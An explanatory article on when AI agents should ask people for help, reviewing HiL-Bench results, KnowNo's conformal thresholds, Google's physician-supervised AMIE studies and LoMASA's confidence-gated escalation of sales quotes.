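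HiL-Bench also makes getting help easier than it is in practice, because the simulated person is always available and gives complete answers. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people answer a planning agent's questions and accept or reject its plans. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

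### Newer models

Models have improved quickly on HiL-Bench. In Trinh and colleagues' extended results, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks. By early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These figures appear to be the share of all tasks solved at least once in three runs. The best current models, which have to ask for missing information, do about as well as the four models in the original study did when they were given all of it (75% to 89%).

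Some of the rise may not come from better judgment about when to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Two hundred of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Later models also do not always score higher. Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent addition, scores 50.3%, compared with 62.0% for Gemini 4 Argon.

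Current models do much worse when they have to work out which missing facts matter. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld facts about the day's conditions. Optimisation software calculated how much each fact mattered, using a quantity called regret:

regret = the minimum over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

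A plan's loss is how far it falls short of the best plan, and a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Regret is the loss still possible if the agent chooses the safest plan it can without asking. If the same plan is best whatever the missing information turns out to be, regret is zero and asking is pointless. In a candy-blending task, an unrecorded price for glucose syrup cut the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stayed the same, so the regret was zero. An unrecorded maltose price changed the best blend, and its regret was 0.093.

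Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with lookalikes that didn't affect the best plan. For example, one van's early return time might rule out a route while another van's made no difference. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the lookalikes, so they were only slightly better at finding important facts than lookalikes. GPT-6.1 Sol was the strongest of the three, but in 58% of tasks its first plan couldn't be carried out. Its average loss was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts. On one set of larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the important facts.

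This test's rules made asking for help harder than it often is. People and simulated users were supposed to answer only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. A real dispatcher might well answer that question by mentioning that one driver has to be back by ten.

### When an answer comes too late

How much an answer helps also depends on when the agent gets it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the share of tasks requiring 6 to 20 actions that agents solved at least once in three runs.

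| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (what to produce) | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input (which data to use) | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Learning the goal 10% of the way through the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through. The evidence for this is weak, since the gain at 30% and 50% was only three percentage points in a small sample. In coding tasks with a missing rule or limit, though, supplying it at 90% of the run still raised success from 56% to 68%.

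When agents could choose for themselves, they tended to ask late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks appear only after the agent explores, so asking only at the very start would miss them. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read freely but have it ask before doing anything that depends on the answer. For example, a refund agent could read the order and the policy, then ask about a gap before promising the customer anything.

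### Telling an agent that it must ask

The simplest way to change when an agent asks for help is to change its instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up to HiL-Bench, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told commercial coding agents that they must ask questions and would fail otherwise, and barred them from inferring answers from existing code. With these instructions, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved only 12% of tasks with the same instructions.

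An instruction that works for one agent may therefore do little for another, and each agent still decides for itself whether it has found a gap. The alternative is an external rule that determines when the agent must ask.

### KnowNo: a threshold for the whole plan

An early rule of this kind came from robotics. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

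1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system discards every option that scores below a fixed threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns confidence scores into sets of options with a known chance of containing the right one. The developers collect N example situations, label the correct action in each, and record the model's confidence in that action. To include the correct action with probability 1 − ε, they choose a threshold that the recorded confidence met in (N + 1)(1 − ε) examples, rounded up. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the confidence must have met the threshold in 341 of them.

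This works because, if a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its correct action is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of clearing the threshold. (Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

When plans have several steps, each example is a whole plan, scored by the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step. If the model's confidence in three correct actions is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the plan scores 0.2. When the lowest score meets the threshold, the others do too, so the developers can use one threshold for the whole plan without multiplying the steps' probabilities or assuming that errors are independent.

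Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A comparison method without conformal calibration reached about the same success rate by asking at 72% of steps and in every trial.

The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence scores are, but poor scores make the robot ask for help more often. If the model is often confidently wrong, the correct actions in the examples have low scores, which lowers the threshold. More options then pass it, so the robot asks even in some cases it could have handled alone. In a kitchen task with an 85% target, switching from Google's PaLM 2 to the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the rate of asking from 67% to 86%.

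The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the model has an accurate description of the objects present. It covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen task, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The 85% is an average, so the robot may do worse in ambiguous situations.

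*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) later found that KnowNo could ask unnecessary or badly chosen questions. It gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a soda and offers a choice of Coke, Sprite or an apple. KnowNo's success measure counts this as correct if the person wanted any of the three. The paper therefore added an overask rate, the share of clear tasks in which the robot is uncertain, and an overstep rate, the share of its confident choices that are wrong. Its method shows the model worked examples of similar decisions before the model scores the options, and the paper reports that this reduced needless questions while keeping the statistical guarantee.

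### Learning when help would have mattered

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent rule that doesn't assume new cases resemble old ones. It limits how often the agent acts alone in cases where help would have improved the result. If help would have improved 100 refunds and the shop sets the limit at 10%, the agent should settle no more than about 10 of them alone.

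The agent first drafts an answer, and a separate score estimates whether help would improve it. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent has to get help. When the agent acts alone, nobody learns whether help would have improved its answer, so the system also seeks help in a small random share of the cases that score below the threshold. If help improves many of those answers, the system lowers the threshold and the agent has to seek help more often.

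Kiyani and colleagues compared this rule with letting Gemini 2.5 Flash decide when to get help with medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. In all four, the model got help much less often under the rule, and the share of missed opportunities was similar or lower.

The random checks are especially useful for an agent like GPT-5.4, which guesses confidently and gives little sign that anything is missing. But the rule counts every request for help the same, whether it takes an employee ten seconds or an hour. It also determines only when the agent needs help, so an agent that asks about the wrong detail could still issue the wrong refund.

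## AMIE: the AI interviews the patient and a physician decides

KnowNo asks a person for help only when the model's confidence scores leave more than one option open. A deployer can instead decide in advance which types of steps the agent handles and which a person handles, regardless of how easy the case is or how confident the agent is.

Google took this approach with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients by text chat and works out possible diagnoses. A July 2025 version, called guardrailed AMIE, takes the patient's history by itself but may not tell the patient what is wrong or what to do about it. It drafts a summary, diagnosis and plan for a physician, who edits them and decides whether the patient receives them.

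A fixed boundary is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. But a physician has to review every case, including the many that the agent would have got right.

### How the system enforces the boundary

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines individualised medical advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test, drug or referral, tailored to one patient. Guardrailed AMIE has three parts, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each helps keep such advice from reaching the patient before a physician approves it.

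The first part asks the patient about symptoms and medical history, forms a private list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what it has learned and invites corrections. Its instructions forbid advice, but patients often press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

A second part therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains advice, this part rewrites it, up to three times. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

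In tests on older AMIE conversations that medical students had labelled, this checker classified 96% of replies correctly. Those conversations averaged about 13 replies each, so if errors were independent, the checker would misjudge at least one reply in roughly 40% of them. Many of those errors would be false alarms, which lead only to a needless rewrite, and the first part rarely offers advice anyway.

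The third part writes up the case as a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reports, objective findings, the assessment and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the note and the message alongside the full transcript, and can edit everything except the transcript. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

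### The simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented medical cases. Patient actors played each case by text chat three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners, and 10 physician assistants worked under the same ban on advice as AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had produced them, and independent physicians rated the results.

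| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations that kept to the ban on advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
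| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

AMIE took the most complete histories and produced the best final results. It was about as compliant as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a difference of only one case in 60. Only one evaluator judged each consultation, and what counts as advice can be unclear. Three medical students who labelled the older conversations agreed only 80% of the time. The evaluators found no consultation in which AMIE definitely gave advice, compared with three for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and nine for the physicians. One physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were on order and that the dose needed adjusting, before the supervising physician had approved anything.

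A Gemini model scored the diagnoses and plans against the answer key, which could favour a system built on Gemini. But the independent physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans highest, so the ranking doesn't depend only on the automatic scores.

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The true saving is probably smaller, because the reviewing physician asked for a follow-up in 6.7% of cases. If each follow-up took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%. Physicians also found the editing mentally demanding, and AMIE's long notes took slightly more time to review than the clinicians' notes.

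### Did the ban handicap the clinicians?

The ban almost certainly made the clinicians look worse than they are. They had no training in withholding advice or in consulting by text. Medical schools often teach students to link each question to a possible diagnosis, so physicians may find it unnatural to take a history without discussing what it suggests. Nursing courses emphasize hearing the patient's whole story more, which may partly explain why the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians. They also had a median of eight and six years of experience, compared with 4.5 for the physicians. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of the professions.

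No group of clinicians worked without the ban, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the chat format. AMIE had also outperformed physicians in earlier simulations without the ban, but those physicians had to work by text too. The gap between 82% and 53% is therefore poor evidence about how AMIE compares with a physician who can see, hear and examine the patient.

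### The clinic study

A later study let physicians work in their usual way. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston hospital's primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The study appeared as a preprint in March, and The Lancet has since published it (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

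AMIE was less restricted in this study than guardrailed AMIE was. At the end of the chat, it told patients what their diagnosis might be and, if they asked, which next steps they could discuss with their physician. The physician received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient and made the decisions. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers kept for comparison and did not show to patients or physicians.

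Because AMIE could now mention diagnoses, a second physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. This supervisor had to stop the chat if someone was in immediate danger, the AI caused the patient serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The result is also weak evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who had one.

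Supervisors sometimes stepped in to clarify or correct. The preprint reports three such cases, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number in the published study at up to six. In one case, AMIE had placed a patient's past surgery in the future. Such mistakes may be typical of language models. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians traced 64% to 72% of the models' remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge.

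Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the final diagnosis in each patient's records eight weeks later. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's first choice was right in 56% of cases, one of its first three in 75%, and one of its first seven in 90%. The records are an imperfect standard. In 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the treating physician had often read AMIE's list before making the diagnosis. AMIE was somewhat less accurate in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

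Three evaluators then rated AMIE's and the physicians' diagnoses and plans for each patient, without knowing which was which. The table shows how many of the 98 cases received the top rating on a five-point scale.

| | AMIE | Physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 59 | 66 | 0.6 |
| Plan: appropriate | 64 | 74 | 0.1 |
| Plan: safe | 86 | 87 | 1.0 |
| Plan: cost-effective | 66 | 86 | 0.004 |
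| Plan: practical | 73 | 91 | 0.003 |

The physicians' plans were clearly more practical and cost-effective. The other differences could be due to chance, but with 98 cases the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the physicians in diagnosis or appropriateness. When evaluators compared the two plans side by side, they preferred the physician's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated the other 47 pairs equal.

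The physicians had far more information than AMIE. They could examine patients and read their medical records, and they usually had AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. (Google has since tried AMIE in video consultations, but only in simulations, as Palepu (2026) reports in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*.) The researchers also cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the length of the shorter one, which mostly removed entries from AMIE's. The blinding was also imperfect. Evaluators made a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right.

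### Are AMIE's weaker steps the ones reserved for physicians?

In the clinic, physicians wrote more practical and cheaper management plans than AMIE, which is evidence for leaving that step to them. The simulations give less support, because AMIE's plans included only 39% of the recommended next steps but the clinicians' plans included even fewer. Under the rule for deferring a step, an agent's weakness matters only relative to the person who would take over.

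The evidence for reserving diagnosis for physicians is weaker. AMIE did better than the clinicians in the simulations, and the clinic study found no significant difference between AMIE and physicians. But no one has shown that AMIE could safely diagnose alone. Its first-choice diagnosis was wrong for 44% of the clinic patients, and the study doesn't give a comparable figure for physicians.

History-taking, the step AMIE does alone, appears to be its strongest. In the clinic, evaluators gave it the top rating for exploring the main complaint in 97 of 98 cases. It did less well at asking about past illnesses and medication, with top ratings in 83 and 81 cases. In the simulations it covered more warning signs than either group of clinicians, but still missed 36% of them. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask every question on the lists of warning signs.

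A boundary based on AMIE's confidence would probably have done no better. In the clinic study, AMIE's confidence rose as each chat went on, whether or not its first diagnosis was right, and its uncertainty didn't differ significantly between cases it got right and cases it got wrong.

### Legal responsibility and measured competence

Vedadi and colleagues justify the boundary on legal grounds. Diagnosing and treating individual patients are regulated activities, and a licensed professional must remain accountable for them. This requirement is not evidence that physicians do these steps better than the AI, and a boundary based on performance could be different.

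Some American states let nurse practitioners practise independently, while others require a physician's supervision. A nurse practitioner who moves from one state to another can therefore lose the right to decide alone without losing any skill. Similarly, the Boston clinic cancelled one patient's video appointment because she was outside Massachusetts that day.

The clinic study excluded patients for both kinds of reason. The hospital's ethics board didn't allow pregnant patients to take part, and the researchers left out mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. Good test results would remove the reason for excluding mental health complaints, but pregnant patients would stay excluded until the board changed its mind. Even these simple categories were hard to apply in advance, because the reason recorded for a visit wasn't always what the patient wanted to discuss.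 Two patients turned out to belong to an excluded group only during the chat.

A deployer needs to know why each step is reserved for a physician. If the reason is that the agent is less competent, measurements showing that it has improved can justify giving it the step. If the reason is legal, a physician must approve the decision even when the review doesn't improve it. The approval then establishes who is responsible, but it isn't evidence that the physician would have caught a mistake.

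### How an error could get past the physician

An incomplete history is especially hard to catch because everything on the physician's screen may be accurate. If AMIE never asks a patient with back pain about numbness, the physician will notice the gap only if they think of the question themselves. In guardrailed AMIE, the reviewing physician can't ask the patient directly and has to request a follow-up consultation. Reviewers told Vedadi and colleagues that they wanted more ways to reach the patient.

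Other errors arise when AMIE writes up the case. In one simulated case, AMIE overlooked pain in the patient's upper right abdomen and so argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who checks the transcript can catch such an error if the patient mentioned the pain. But AMIE bases its assessment partly on its own summary of the history, and it writes its message to the patient from the whole note. An early error can therefore carry through the summary, diagnosis and message, and their consistency may reassure a reviewer who reads only the drafts.

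Such errors were no more common in AMIE's notes (12.5%) than in those of the physicians (21%) or the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (14.3%). Vedadi and colleagues say reviewers consistently corrected the errors, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the edits, not a count.

The reviewers saw a clinically important reason to edit AMIE's plan in half of the cases, often to add tests or send the patient for more urgent care. Yet the independent physicians found that editing improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Editing improved the physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. The independent physicians also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases.

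Part of this pattern is to be expected, because better drafts are harder to improve and easier to make worse. Reviewers and independent physicians may also have disagreed about what makes a good note. Many edits only shortened AMIE's text, for instance by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and some reviewers wrote with billing in mind. Editing did improve AMIE's recommendations for follow-up care, where the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had done better than AMIE.

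Still, AMIE's top diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 cases. Since editing improved the diagnoses in only four, most of the wrong ones probably remained after review. We can't tell from the data whether reviewers missed them because they were swayed by the drafts or because the cases were hard. To find out, researchers could plant known errors in some drafts and have other physicians diagnose the same patients from the transcript alone. General experiments on over-reliance suggest that the drafts had some influence, but they don't measure how much for this task.

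The clinic offered a better safeguard, because the physician met the patient and could ask about whatever AMIE had missed. Physicians said that AMIE's summaries let them spend the visit checking information instead of gathering it. In 25 of the 44 surveys from physicians who had read the material, the physician thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Supervisors worried that physicians might settle on AMIE's suggestions too early. A clinic could test this by having physicians record their own diagnosis before they see AMIE's list. It could then count how often they change a wrong diagnosis to a right one after seeing the list, and how often they change a right one to a wrong one.

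## LoMASA: dividing a sales quote among code, a model and people

LoMASA (Local Multi-Agent Sales Assistant; Liu and Du, 2026) revises price quotes for business customers, who often change the quantity, ask for a discount or want longer to pay. Fixed rules, like AMIE's boundary, send some quotes to a manager, and confidence thresholds like KnowNo's determine which of the others a salesperson has to decide. Everything runs on one desktop computer, so customer and pricing data can stay inside the company.

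### One quote, step by step

Suppose a company has offered a product at $100 a unit with 60 days to pay, and each unit costs the company $87. The customer writes back asking for a 6% discount.

A language model reads the message and turns it into a structured record (a counter-offer, 6%). Ordinary code then does the arithmetic. If P is the list price, d the discount, u the unit cost, t the days allowed for payment and r the annual cost of financing, the price after discount and the margin are

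p = P(1 − d)

margin = (p − u − p × r × t/365) / p

With r at 6%, the discounted price is $94, financing costs $0.93, and the margin is 6.5%.

The code then sends a quote to the manager if its margin is below 5% or its discount is above 8%, the most a salesperson may grant. This quote meets neither condition, but it is still risky because the company's costs can change overnight, and a 1.6% rise would push the margin below 5%.

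The same model therefore answers two multiple-choice questions. The first is whether to commit, commit with conditions, or hold, and the second is whether to escalate the quote to a manager. The prompt contains the calculated figures, recent cost changes, and the eight most similar past cases with their outcomes.

Each question has its own confidence threshold. If both answers meet their thresholds, the system keeps them. If either doesn't, a slower second model reasons about the case in writing and answers again, and its answer replaces only the uncertain one. If the second model's confidence is also too low, the salesperson decides. The second model also drafts the reply to the customer or a brief for the manager, and code checks every number in the draft.

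### How LoMASA reads confidence and sets thresholds

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. In LoMASA, each answer option is a single token, so the system can read the options' probabilities before the model writes anything. It rescales them to add up to 1, chooses the most probable option and uses that option's probability as the confidence. If the model gives 0.80 to committing with conditions, 0.15 to holding and 0.05 to committing outright, the system chooses to commit with conditions, and its confidence is 0.80.

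The rescaling can also correct overconfidence. If zᵢ is the logarithm of the model's probability for option i, the adjusted probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, the 0.80 in the example drops to 0.59. Liu and Du used 300 simulated episodes to fit a separate T for each question. Each episode consisted of one quote and two to four changes to it.

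They used the same episodes to set the thresholds, choosing the lowest value at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong. Suppose 200 answers have a confidence of at least 0.74, and 20 of them are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 adds 20 more answers, 6 of them wrong, which raises the error rate to 11.8%, so the threshold stays at 0.74. The first model's actual thresholds were 0.739 for committing and 0.619 for escalating, and the second model's was 0.997.

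The 10% target is an average, and the answers that barely qualify are wrong much more often. If the confidence is well calibrated, an answer at the 0.739 threshold is wrong 26% of the time, and one at 0.619 is wrong 38% of the time. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on the costs of an error and of a person's time, which the 10% target doesn't include. Under the rule for deferring a step, and assuming that the person is always right, a threshold of 0.739 is appropriate when an error costs 3.8 times as much as the person's time, and 0.619 when it costs 2.6 times as much. An order sold below the floor could easily cost more than either multiple. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) shows how a deployer can estimate the cost of the person's time. For content moderation, it multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly rate.

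A 10% error target is especially weak for the escalation question. In the test, only 49 of the 869 decisions that the two rules didn't cover were risky. A model that escalated none of the 869 would be wrong on 5.6% of them, so it would meet the target while missing all 49 risky ones. A company that cares about those cases needs a separate limit on how many the system may miss.

Letting the model choose its own threshold would be worse than setting one explicitly, because switching models could then silently change how much risk the company accepts. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. They estimate that GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the stated accuracy passed 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%.

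### Where 1,512 decisions went

Liu and Du tested LoMASA on 500 new simulated episodes.

| Who settled the decision | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, because a rule applied | 643 | 42.5% |
| LoMASA automatically | 574 | 38.0% |
| Salesperson | 295 | 19.5% |

"Automatically" means that the salesperson didn't have to decide. In 53 of the 574 cases the model escalated the quote, so a manager still had to look at it. That leaves 521 decisions, or 34.5%, that no person had to make.

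The comparison system applied the pricing policy at the current day's cost and escalated a quote only when one of the two rules required it. The table compares the two systems on the 574 decisions that LoMASA settled.

| | LoMASA | Rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer on whether to commit | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Commitments whose margin was below the floor the next day | 15 (2.61%) | 26 (4.53%) |
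| Quotes escalated to the manager | 53 | 0 |
| Justified escalations | 11 | 0 |

All of the reduction in risk comes from the 11 justified escalations. Escalating 53 quotes at random would have caught two or three of the 26 risky ones, so the model did better than chance. But the manager had to read about five quotes to find each risky one. These reviews are worthwhile only if a below-floor order costs more than five times as much as a review, and if managers stop such orders. They might not, since they don't know the next day's cost either.

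Across all 869 decisions outside the rules, LoMASA made 90 unnecessary escalations. Of the 49 risky cases, it escalated 11, deferred 23 to the salesperson and missed 15. No salespeople took part in the study, so nobody knows how many of the 23 they would have caught.

The two thresholds also don't limit the error rate for the decision as a whole. Among the automatic decisions, about 61 answers on committing and 57 on escalating (42 unnecessary escalations and 15 missed risks) were wrong. Both error rates are close to the 10% target. The 15 missed risks were wrong on both questions, but the other errors may have been on different quotes. So between 11% and 18% of the automatic decisions had at least one wrong answer. A company that wants 90% of its decisions to be entirely right needs a stricter target for each question.

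### Does this step need a language model?

The identical accuracy on committing is unsurprising because the prompt gives the model the current margin and its distance from the policy's limits. The model mostly reproduces the rule. It mainly adds an estimate of when the rule's answer is likely to be wrong.

Code might be able to provide a confidence score too, by measuring how far a quote is from the nearest limit. A quote with a 6.5% margin is more exposed to a cost rise than one with 12%. Liu and Du didn't test this, so it's unclear whether the language model is worth having for this step.

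Much of the model's skill at escalation came from the past cases in its prompt. Without them, the first model's accuracy on escalation fell from 89.7% to 71.6%, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.63. A simple vote among the eight most similar cases would have been another useful comparison. Liu and Du call LoMASA training-free, and it doesn't change the models' weights, but it does draw its cases from 1,000 episodes with known outcomes. A company without such records would probably get worse results.

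### Option probabilities against stated confidence

Liu and Du also had the first model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. On the commit question, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.125 for stated confidence and 0.016 for option probabilities. Adjusting the temperature didn't reduce the gap for option probabilities. Option probabilities were also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because asking for a number changed the model's answers. Accuracy was 73.8% with stated confidence and 79.5% with option probabilities.

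Other studies disagree about which method is better. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the two methods were about equally well calibrated on a knowledge test in English, but stated confidence was worse in African languages, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.43. LoMASA should avoid that problem, because the deciding model gets its prompt in the same language whatever language the customer used.

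Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The AUROC of the token probabilities averaged 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. The effect was much smaller in multiple-choice questions like LoMASA's, but Kim and Kang still advise setting a threshold with the same prompt the system will use.

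LoMASA's good calibration may also depend on its model. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Qwen3 was among the exceptions, and LoMASA uses a later Qwen model. If a company switched to another model, almost every answer might pass the threshold. The company might also get no probabilities at all, as Michael and colleagues found with OpenAI's o3.

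### The second model changed almost nothing

The second model settled only 1.5% of the commit questions. Liu and Du also had it decide every case in 30 episodes, and its answers matched the first model's on all 53 decisions that the first model had settled alone. Its median time was 47 seconds per decision, compared with under three seconds for LoMASA as a whole.

Its answers to the uncertain questions were a little better, and using them raised accuracy on committing from 79.5% to 81.2% across the whole test. But its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Including its answers raised the calibration error from 0.018 to 0.075, and with a threshold of 0.997, most of the uncertain cases still went to the salesperson.

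The written reasoning may be the cause. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. The reasoning had usually settled on an answer before the model gave it, so the answer got a high probability even when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated attempts remained a reliable signal of correctness. LoMASA could use agreement instead, but each attempt would take the second model about half a minute. Liu and Du suggest dropping the second model from the decision and keeping it for writing.

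### What the simulation leaves out

Liu and Du tested message reading separately from decisions. The first model read all 600 test messages correctly, but the messages came from templates and each changed only one detail. For the 1,512 decisions, the researchers supplied the correct details, so a misread message could not affect the result. A real customer might write "same terms as last time, but take off another 2%". If the model recorded a total discount of 2%, the code would calculate an exact margin for the wrong quote, and the later checks would not catch the error.

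The correct decisions come from the same pricing-policy formulas as the rules, applied to the next day's cost, so the test measures how well a system anticipates small cost movements. It leaves out much of what a salesperson would consider, such as whether the customer might go elsewhere. The costs come from a supply-chain trading game, and only 12 of the 1,512 decisions involve sudden cost jumps. The share of decisions settled automatically also depends on the simulated markups and discounts, so it could be very different at a real company.

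Confidence thresholds can also stop working as conditions change. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested a system that predicted film ratings and used the amount of past data as its confidence. For new users, discarding more of the least confident predictions steadily reduced the average error. When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, discarding the least confident 10% reduced the error, but discarding 25% made it larger than discarding none. Liu and Du tested on games and customers that weren't used for setup, but they didn't test whether the thresholds would still work in a later market.

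LoMASA's estimated saving of 6.3 hours per 100 decisions assumes that a salesperson needs ten minutes for each one. The study didn't measure how long people take, and the estimate leaves out the manager's time on unnecessary escalations.

### Parts of the design that could work elsewhere

Assigning calculation to code is the easiest part to copy. *CIFQA* (2026) also uses code to calculate interest, day counts and tax deductions when answering financial questions. A shop could use code to calculate a refund and block any payment above a fixed limit. The code still needs the right formula. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues had models write programs for medical calculations. They checked the 55 formulas in their benchmark against current guidelines and flagged 16 as possibly outdated, misused or containing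 wrong coefficients.

Checking the numbers in a draft is useful but limited. All 100 of LoMASA's sample texts passed, although only 29 were replies to customers. The check accepts any value that the code produced or the policy contains, so a reply offering the maximum discount of 8% instead of the agreed 6% would pass. LoMASA also checks for replies that promise too much, but it uses a language model to do so.

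Evidence from real work supports setting separate thresholds for parts of a task. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in government use in Bangladesh. A model drafts each record from a scanned page, and a person always checks it. The check is quick if the model's confidence in every field is at least 0.99. The owners' names and addresses reached 0.99 on only 0.6% of pages, so a single threshold for the whole record would send nearly everything to a full check. For the numeric fields alone, 51% of pages qualified, and 98.9% of those were entirely correct.

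The fields in these records are longer than LoMASA's single-token options, so it matters which token's probability is used as the confidence. On index pages, the probability of a field's first token was barely better than chance at identifying errors, because the misread digit often came later. The lowest token probability in the field identified errors well, with an AUROC of about 0.96.

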